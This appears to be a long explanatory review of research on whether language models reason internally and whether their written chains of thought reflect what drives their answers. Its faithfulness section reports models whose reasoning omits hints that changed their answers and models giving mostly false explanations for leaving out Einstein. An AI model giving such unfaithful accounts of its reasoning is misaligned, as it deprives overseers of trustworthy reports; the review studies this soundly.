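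Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, did well on fixed values and was right about 90 percent of the time when new values replaced old ones. It did no better than guessing among five options when values were swapped, even on short sequences and in the best of six text formats. The depth limit can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Olmo-3 with added recurrent layers, which carry a state from token to token and can in theory follow any number of swaps, did no better. Small models with these layers did learn to track swaps when the researchers trained them on the task, so ordinary training text probably provides too little training on it. Small models were also nearly perfect on fixed values in one format but close to guessing when the same sequence described cells in a spreadsheet, which suggests that they don't keep a general record of the situation.

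Four leading models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on the first two kinds of update. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Models of this kind can write out intermediate steps, so depth alone is unlikely to explain the failures. Small errors might be enough to explain them, since a model that got each update right 99.9 percent of the time would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 5,000 updates without a mistake. When new values replace old ones, a later update erases an earlier mistake, but after a swap or an addition the mistake remains.

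These tests measure answers, so they do not show what the models represent internally. The results fit Levinstein's view, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, that language models form "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", which operate alongside shallower rules. Othello-GPT's late-game predictions are a small, well-documented example of such a mixture. There is good evidence that models trained on ordinary text reliably track values that stay fixed or get replaced, but not that they reliably track long chains in which each state depends on the one before.

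## Do models chain inferences internally?

Researchers call "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" a two-hop question, because the answer depends on two facts in sequence. If a model answers "eight" without writing anything first, it may have worked out "spider" as an intermediate step in its activations, which is known as latent reasoning. It may also have memorised the answer from a text about eight-legged web-spinners, or it may use a shortcut, such as giving "eight" a high probability whenever "webs" and "legs" occur close together.

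A model is less likely to have memorized the answer to a question that combines facts in an unusual way. For example, the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death is radon, since he died at 86, but few writers have had a reason to connect the two. A good set of such questions also has many possible answers, so that guessing the most common one rarely works. Researchers can even invent the facts, which ensures that no existing text combines them.

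These precautions show that a model has combined two facts but not how. To find out, researchers look for the intermediate step in the activations and change it. If the model has memorised that web-spinners have eight legs, editing a "spider" step should not affect its answer. If it infers the answer, replacing "spider" with "ant" should produce "6", which it would be unlikely to learn from texts about web-spinning animals.

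In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a representation of Texas was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced this representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. A much larger set of experiments followed in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

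### Finding words that the model has not written

Replacing "spider" in an activation requires knowing which direction stands for it. The Anthropic researchers found such directions with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which measures what an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

Suppose we change the activation h at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that position and at later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian matrix, records how much each number in a final activation moves when we change each number in h. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over all starting positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

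J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own output matrix, W, then turns the result into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, averaged over many contexts.

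The average includes later positions because a model can retrieve a fact before the text mentions it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up many facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches his surname, including that he played basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", but it could easily come up soon after. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer, so it looks only for the next word. Nanda attributes most of the new method's advantage in the paper's tests to its use of later words.

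The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few such directions can describe. It holds readable content from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. They compare it to the "global workspace" proposed by a theory in neuroscience, a small store of information that many otherwise separate brain processes can access.

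### From a spider to an ant

When Claude processes the question about web-spinning animals, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's values along the directions for "spider" and "ant". If these values were 5 and 1, for example, the edit would be:

new h = h − 4 × (spider direction) + 4 × (ant direction)

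With this edit at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the original intermediate answer with a random one of the same type. They counted an edit as successful only if the model's top answer became the correct one for the replacement. An edit that merely damaged the model would also produce wrong answers, but would rarely produce that specific one. The edits succeeded in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

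The edit could also work simply because the directions overlap. If the direction for "spider" partly overlaps with the direction for "eight", and "ant" with "six", then swapping the animals would also slightly swap the answers. The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each edit worked. Swapping the intermediates (here, the animals) took effect about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the model uses the animal to find the number.

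Nanda also considers whether a model might work out "the capital of the country that makes champagne" without identifying France as a separate step. It might represent a general quality of Frenchness and, in parallel, that the question asks for a capital, and adding the two could give "Paris". If so, swapping "Paris" should work about as well as swapping "France" in the same layers. It did not in Claude, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely there.

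Nanda and two junior researchers tried to reproduce the results in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They confirmed the paper's core claims, but for multi-hop facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, involving pairs such as France and Paris that have a simple geometric relationship in the activations. He may be right, but the evidence for genuine two-step recall is still much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

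Some of the other Claude experiments are harder to explain by associations between facts. In one, the prompt listed a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told the model whether the latest result had made it happy or sad. The model should repeat its choice if happy and switch if sad. At the full stop ending the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both. Nanda found this particularly convincing, because there is no obvious reason for the model to encode a decision about strategy at a full stop unless later steps use it.

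In another experiment, Claude had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line, which went on to end in "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "the morning light". The edit therefore changed an earlier word, "coming", to suit the new rhyme. (Nanda's team failed to reproduce this in Qwen, perhaps because of an error on their part or because the model is weaker.)

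### One intermediate for several questions

A model that makes inferences should be able to use the same intermediate conclusion in different ways. Someone who has worked out that a wine comes from France can name the country's capital, currency or language. If a model had instead memorised the answer to each question about each wine separately, it would have no shared step for researchers to edit.

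Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of this. The researchers gave Claude four prompts about France and made the same edit each time, replacing its internal representation of "France" with that of "China". Claude then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. It must therefore have used the edited representation to work out all four answers.

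The researchers tried 192 swaps in all among countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The expected answer ranked first in 76 cases, or 40 percent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly active along its lens direction. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in directions that the lens misses.

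The model's weights are consistent with a shared format. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small group of attention heads seems to specialise in copying this content between positions. These connections would explain how one representation can feed many different computations, but their strength alone does not show what those computations are.

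### Which part of the activation matters

The lens is designed to find representations that lead to words, so it could miss others that contribute just as much to the reasoning. To check, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates in the set. This gave a direction much like the truth directions other researchers have found by comparing averages.

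They split each direction into two parts: one that a combination of up to 25 lens directions could describe, and everything left over. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the replacement |
|---|---|
| The original lens directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
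| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space values held at their normal level | 6% |

The 28 percent in the third row could mean that the model has a second route for its reasoning, or that later layers detect the change outside the J-space and write the new concept into the J-space. The last row favours the second explanation, because the effect nearly disappears when the researchers prevent the J-space from changing. So a small part of the representation accounts for most of the effect on the answer, and most of what a probe could read as "China" has little direct effect.

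This is unusually strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate, because it shows where the effect occurs as well as that it exists. But even the best edit failed on about four in ten prompts. In those cases, the lens may have captured the concept badly, or the model may have answered from memory or by a shortcut. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### The order of the steps

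A chain of inferences should produce its intermediate results in order. The researchers tested this on Opus 4.5 with the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires finding 21, then 42, then 49. The model answered correctly without writing out any steps. None of the three numbers appeared in the lens during the first third of the network. All three then began to rise in the rankings together, but 21 reached the top about 71 percent of the way through, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Edits that did not depend on the lens took effect at the same depths, which makes it less likely that the lens created the pattern.

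Claude could do simple arithmetic during an unrelated task. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in one set of layers and "seven" in later ones, while the model wrote only the copied sentence.

Intermediate facts do not always appear in sequence. Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen, though they again noted that the fault may have been theirs. In the Michael Jordan example, the answer is available before the model reaches the words that ask for a sport. The later layers then have to select "basketball" from facts the model has already looked up. An inference can therefore be real even if its parts become available in a different order from the one a person would use to explain it, so the absence of an ordered sequence does not show that the model took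 a shortcut.

### What happens without the workspace

If the J-space carries intermediate steps in general, suppressing it should harm multi-step reasoning more than other abilities. To test this, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens directions at each token position. They left in place any direction whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply stop the model from giving its answer. They tried three strengths of the edit, which differed in how many layers it covered.

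Sonnet 4.5 had answered nearly all of the two-hop questions correctly, but with the strongest suppression its accuracy fell to almost zero. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its predictions on ordinary documents changed much less than its answers to the two-hop questions.

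Suppressing the J-space also harmed tasks other than multi-step reasoning. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, as did performance on trivia questions, many of which need only one fact. The tasks the model could still do mostly involve choosing among a few options or copying something from the text, and these may be easier for a damaged model for reasons unrelated to inference. So the result shows that latent reasoning depends on the J-space, but not that the J-space is mainly for reasoning. Suppression did much less harm on school mathematics problems when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

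A more precise experiment changed only the task and kept the underlying information the same. While Claude processed a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The researchers found the same division across eight passages. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and another for explicit report and flexible reasoning.

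A similar test used the number of characters in a line of text, which models track so that they can start a new line at the right point. In a passage with lines of about 46 characters, the researchers changed every count in the forties in the J-space to the matching number in the sixties. When asked for the line length, the model answered 65, but it still broke lines in the usual place. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, its answer changed from F to S. The count therefore entered the J-space when a further step required it, while line breaking, a practised skill, used the same information elsewhere.

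Claude does much of its ordinary text prediction, including some quite complicated tracking, without the representations it uses for flexible inference. Good writing is therefore poor evidence that a model has reasoned about what it writes. This division also helps to explain why critics and defenders can both find support in the same model.

### Limits of the lens and the invited commentary

The lens can identify only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and a reader has to guess that they belong together. The lens's word lists also have no structure. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list does not show that the eight legs belong to the spider. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and they do not know whether the early layers lack such concepts or hold them in a form that the lens cannot read.

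The experiments show what the J-space contains and that later steps use it, but not how a concept gets there. For example, we know that "spider" helps to produce "eight", but we do not have a full account of how the network gets from the clue to "spider". The researchers also cannot yet predict whether the model will need the J-space for a new task.

Anthropic also published responses from outside experts. Nanda is convinced that Claude has some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives a useful approximation of it. He is less sure of the finer claims about its properties, some of which may not hold in other models. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors call the research highly significant but are unsure about parts of the case for a global workspace.

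The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, see many parallels between language models and the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they point out that a single forward pass lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain. But the layers still carry out steps one after another, so depth could partly take the place of time. The comparison is therefore reasonable for a short inference, but a person can keep working on a problem for as long as necessary, whereas the number of layers is fixed.

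Dehaene and colleagues also questioned the workspace's apparent capacity of 25 concepts, since people can usually hold only three or four items in mind. Later tests suggested that many of the 25 words are facets of the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point across all layers, and only one or two in a single layer. Claude could also keep two concepts active at once when asked, but had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. Limited capacity may therefore restrict latent reasoning, as limited depth does.

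### How many hops models can manage

The spider question is easy, and the edits were needed because a model could have memorised its answer. Harder questions show how far latent reasoning extends. One set, from January 2026, chains unrelated facts such as ages at death, atomic numbers, prize winners and the order in which US states joined the union. In a three-hop example, the model must name the state flower of the state whose place in that order equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. The model has to give the final answer immediately. Always picking the most common answer would be correct less than 5 percent of the time.

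| Correct answers without written reasoning | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. It contains no useful information, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute before answering. It does not add layers. Every model did about as well as guessing on four-hop questions.

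Missing knowledge explains very little of this. Claude Opus 4.5, which did slightly worse than Opus 4, knew 99.7 percent of the individual facts. If it could combine them without difficulty, it would answer about 99 percent of two-hop questions correctly (0.997 × 0.997 = 0.994). With written reasoning, it answered 96.8 percent of all the questions correctly.

These large models may struggle mainly to recall a second fact after they have worked out the first. When the prompt included tables with all the necessary facts, and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of four-hop questions. The model could then find each step by matching text, without recalling anything. One possible reason recall is harder is that the layers that store the second fact come too early in the network. If a model identifies Nebraska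 in a late layer, it cannot send that result back to an earlier layer to look up the state's flower.

Scores have improved greatly since GPT-4, which scored 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three. The exact figures for Gemini 3 Pro are somewhat uncertain, because its written reasoning cannot be switched off in the normal way and a few answers may have relied on hidden text. Its failure on four hops makes this less likely, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too. Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so the current limit may well be higher, although the result for Opus 4.5 shows that a newer model is not always better at this.

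### Facts that models have only just learned

Models do much worse with invented facts. Mikita Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of invented facts through additional training. The models could recall each fact but could not combine two of them without writing out the step in between. Learning two facts therefore does not guarantee that a model can draw the conclusion that follows from them.

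The result's implications for knowledge from pretraining are less clear. A well-known fact appears in many texts, in different wordings and alongside other facts, whereas an invented one may appear in only a few kinds of document. A model may need this variety in training to use a fact as an intermediate step. The Gemini and Opus results show that models can combine at least some familiar facts that are very unlikely to have appeared together. Invented facts give a cleaner test of inference, but tests that use them may underestimate how well models reason with facts they know thoroughly.

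### Two hops after a trillion tokens

Another way to avoid testing memory is to put invented facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025) did this in *Physics of Language Models* with base models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained from scratch, most of them on 1 trillion tokens of carefully filtered web text. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says which of them each of three other people shares a birth year with. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. Random guessing among the three years is right 33.3 percent of the time.

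When the prompt stated the year directly, every model was right at least 99 percent of the time. With the extra hop, almost all of them stayed within five points of guessing. Only the two transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50 percent. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, then:

s + (1 − s) / 3 = 0.5, so s = 0.25

A score of 50 percent would be expected from a model that could solve only a quarter of the questions. Even this advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. Results were similar with other wordings and with questions about things other than birth years.

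These models were given all the facts, so they did not have to recall them. They could retrieve a year but not follow a link to it, which is a more basic failure than those of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This counts against the claim that next-token prediction quickly teaches inference. Models of this size had barely learned one of the simplest cases, even though a trillion tokens of good text contain a vast number of passages in which one statement follows from others. The result also fits the earlier observation that a correct inference often has very little effect on the average loss.

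Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. He expects that larger models may learn the skill from ordinary text, and the Anthropic results give this some support. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude's base model already has and uses the J-space before any post-training. Training on prediction can therefore produce the structure that Claude uses for latent reasoning, but the researchers do not know how large a model has to be for this to happen, or how early in pretraining the structure appears.

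## Does written reasoning carry the inference?

Claude Opus 4.5 got almost all of the multi-hop questions right when it could write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. Its weights and layers were the same as when it had to answer immediately, so the improvement must come from the extra tokens.

### Written steps as memory

When a model writes down a result, that result goes back through the network from the lowest layer. Once the model has written "Nebraska", for example, every layer that stores facts about the state can help it find the state flower. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes written steps as external memory and reports that some attention heads specialise in reading it. When a model is counting, these "iteration heads" attend to "Step 4" as the model produces "Step 5".

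Writing also gets around the depth limit on tracking swaps among five objects. The model writes the full order after each swap, so it only ever has to combine two things:

new order = update(last written order, next swap)

If the last written order is B C A D E and the next swap exchanges positions 1 and 5, the model writes E C A D B. Each swap takes the same small amount of work, no matter how many came before it.

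Pan and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning helped greatly with mathematics and symbolic logic, but much less or not at all with other tasks. We would expect this if written reasoning helps mainly by letting each step use the result of the previous one.

### How much the steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it can write before answering. The number may depend on n, the length of the input:

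| Tokens written before the answer | If n = 1,000 | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only those in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | about 10 | At most those in L, which need very little working memory |
| About n | about 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking swaps, and possibly more |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | With all such powers allowed, exactly those in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

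One example is the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one point to another. Under standard but unproved assumptions, no transformer can solve this for networks of all sizes if it writes no tokens before answering, or only about log n. About n² tokens are enough. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which log n tokens would help.

To prove that written tokens add this much, they show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token stands for one step of the machine. A transformer cannot overwrite earlier tokens, so it has to look up what the machine last wrote at a given place on the tape. This is awkward because attention computes averages. Place 3 appears as 3/6 after six steps and as 3/12 after twelve. The proof removes the difference by rescaling:

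φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / (length of this vector)

Both φ(3/6, 1/6) and φ(3/12, 1/12) equal φ(3, 1). For two places q and k, the dot product of the rescaled vectors is:

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 only if q = k, so the network can detect a match. But it is 0.997 for places 3 and 4, so ordinary attention would mix the two. The proof therefore assumes an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the best match. It also assumes a slightly modified way of normalising activations.

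The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. It also doesn't require the tokens to make sense to a human reader, since any code that records the machine's steps would do. A transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much it may write, according to the later overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

### Joining facts that never appear together

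Limited depth does not explain why a written step also helps with short questions, such as "What is the climate of France's capital?" Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that the reason lies in the training text. A document usually covers things that are closely related. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France is unlikely to mention the climate of Paris. A model therefore learns each link well and the combination badly. If A affects C only through B, it can make up for this by going through B:

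P(C | A) = sum over the values of B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no facts, B matches A 90 percent of the time, and C matches B 90 percent of the time. If A is "yes", the true probability that C is "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A learner that has never seen A and C together might estimate 0.5. Even if it also underestimates both links, at 0.8 instead of 0.9, reasoning through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is much closer to the truth. Prystawski and colleagues prove that reasoning through intermediate steps is less biased than estimating directly for an idealised learner that has seen only neighbouring pairs from such a chain.

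They also tested the idea on small transformers. They created ten random networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another, and trained a separate transformer on a million samples from each. Each sample listed only some variables that were close together in the network, and for 25 strongly related pairs, the two variables never appeared in the same sample. The transformer then had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other. It did significantly better when it first wrote out other variables and their values, which it chose itself. Writing out irrelevant variables did not help, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain.

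When each training sample covered almost all the variables, the transformer did about equally well with and without reasoning steps. Steps also helped little when the samples grouped variables that barely influenced one another, because the transformer had no reliable links to join. Nor did they help with pairs that appeared together in local samples, because the direct estimates were already almost perfect.

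These networks are much simpler than language, but the account fits the finding that language models could combine newly learned, invented facts only when they wrote out their reasoning.

### Do models use the steps they write?

Written steps can help in principle, but a particular answer may not depend on the steps before it. It takes separate evidence to show that different text would have led to a different answer, and that the text reports everything that influenced the answer. For example, a student might glance at a neighbour's answer and then write a derivation that reaches it. If she would have changed her answer on finding a mistake in the derivation, then her answer depends partly on the derivation, even though the derivation leaves out the neighbour's influence.

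In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of whether written reasoning is part of the computation that produces an answer. They altered the reasoning of an assistant with 175 billion weights. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 percent of the time, but the model already got 82 to 96 percent of these right without reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, while replacing it with rows of dots removed the benefit, so the model seems to have used the meaning of the text. Filler text can help other models, though, since counting to 300 helped Gemini 3 Pro with multi-hop questions.

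In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a false step into correct reasoning by Gemma-2-9B, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was then wrong in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics (normal accuracy 86.5 percent), 22.3 percent on exam questions from many subjects (74.8 percent) and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks (57.9 percent). The model therefore followed its written reasoning more closely on tasks where its normal accuracy was lower.

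Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to difficulty and very little to the kind of error, but the kind of error also seems to matter in their own results. On multi-step arithmetic from the hard set, a changed number led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time, while false statements in words did so in at most 24.2 percent of cases. Recovering from a false step doesn't prove that the original reasoning had no effect on the answer. The model still has the question and the earlier steps to work from, and a careful person would also correct an error in their notes.

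Much of a long chain of thought may be unnecessary. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each step. It often jumped to a stable, high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, reported by Quanta Magazine, 30 to 60 percent of steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions. Some of these steps may be checks, which change an answer only when they find a mistake.

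Written reasoning is rarely just a justification for an answer that was fixed from the start, at least when the answer is wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models without special training in reasoning were locked into their wrong answer from the start in 1 to 3 percent of cases, compared with 12.4 percent for a reasoning model.

### Changing one step inside the network

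If a model uses a step, changing the step's content should produce the answer that follows from the new content. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested this with chains of two to six invented facts. The prompt listed facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model wrote out the result of each step. The researchers then changed one fact, ran the model again, and copied the activations at the affected step from the new run into the original one.

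In Qwen3-4B, copying the activations produced the predicted new answer in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent when they were copied to a random position. The edit worked in early and middle layers but had no effect by layer 20 of 36. This fits the idea that a written step re-enters the network at the bottom layers, where it is used in processing later tokens.

Changing the written word worked more often, in 88.2 percent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much models rely on their steps. But the activation edit, made at layer 8, leaves the original word in the text and its activations in the lower layers, so a model could still use the old result. The activation edit's lower success rate could therefore underestimate that reliance.

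The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its score fell from 68.4 percent with two steps to 29.7 percent with six. Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. On seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the one with 175 billion. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflicting results, because the largest model could answer many of Lanham and colleagues' questions without reasoning, while chains of invented facts are hard to follow without writing anything down.

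### Do models report what influenced them?

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both claims in one experiment. The researchers asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted an instruction at the start of the model's reasoning to leave out the most obvious choice, in this case Albert Einstein. The stated reason was either hatred of humans or something milder, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned him.

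| Percent of responses | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious choice in the list, nothing inserted | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Obvious choice in the list, hateful reason inserted | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Obvious choice in the list, mild reason inserted | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Model later gave the hateful reason | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Model later gave the mild reason | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

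The inserted text clearly affected the lists. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than the experiment with invented facts, though, because following an instruction is not the same as drawing an inference. The models' later explanations were mostly false. A typical one was that the list was meant to cover a variety of fields.

More often, researchers add something to the question that could influence the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models misleading cues, such as example questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their reasoning gave other grounds. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned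 it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using hints such as a claim that an expert Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Models acknowledged hints about leaked answer keys 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for a claim that they had previously given the hinted answer.

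These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the average was 53.9 percent when a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, but 97.3 percent with a method that first accepted any matching phrase, such as "professor said". DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent overall, almost twice its score in the 2025 study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The reasoning was still a better guide than the final answer, since words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers.

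Leaving out a hint does not make everything else in the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such texts may be incomplete, because no short text can describe everything that happens in a network. They separated two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(question with hint, old reasoning) − p(question alone, old reasoning)

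effect through the text = p(question alone, new reasoning) − p(question alone, old reasoning)

The "new reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 0.10 at baseline, 0.25 when only the hint is added, and 0.40 when only the reasoning is replaced. The hint's direct effect is then 0.15, and its effect through the text is 0.30. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an effect through the text in all three small models they tested, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

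This is good evidence that the model uses the text to compute its answer, but it does not show that the text is an honest account. A one-sided argument for the professor's answer would have the same effect. Zaman and Srivastava also found that when they sampled 16 reasoning texts per question from one model, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 0.9. If every text had the same chance of mentioning him, a chance of only 13 percent would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89).

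### Should we read the text as thought?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that reading these texts as thoughts is a mistake. They accept that the tokens improve answers, but deny that we have good grounds for treating them as a record, meaningful to a human reader, of how the model reached its solution. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, for instance, highlighted an "aha" in the model's reasoning. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues object that the model has no such internal state, and that its next forward pass differs only in having one more token to process.

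Their group's main experimental support comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with 500 million weights from scratch to find paths through a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training text listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of:

f = (cost of reaching the cell) + (estimated cost from there to the goal)

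Each reasoning step for a maze has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether it is valid. Models trained on correct steps sometimes found the right path after writing invalid ones. Other models were trained on mazes paired with the steps for a different maze. They did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning improved the paths but did not consistently make the steps more valid.

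So text can help a model without describing how the model solves the problem. The experiment does not show that this usually happens in language models. A small network trained on one task can learn to ignore the content of steps that never match the maze. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, changing the content of one step usually produced the answer that followed from the new content.

The conclusion about "aha" is also premature. In experiments on Claude, researchers found words such as "fight" and "switch" in its activations before it had written them, and those words affected what it did next. A written word can therefore reflect an earlier internal state. To test whether "aha" does, researchers would have to look for a change in the activations just before it is written.

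In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares the tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory. He says related words may help, but it barely matters what they are. The locality account also treats written words as aids to retrieval, since writing "Paris" helps a model retrieve facts about the city's climate. On that account, however, the choice of word matters a lot, because a model that wrote "Cairo" would retrieve the wrong climate.

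## Do models represent cause and effect?

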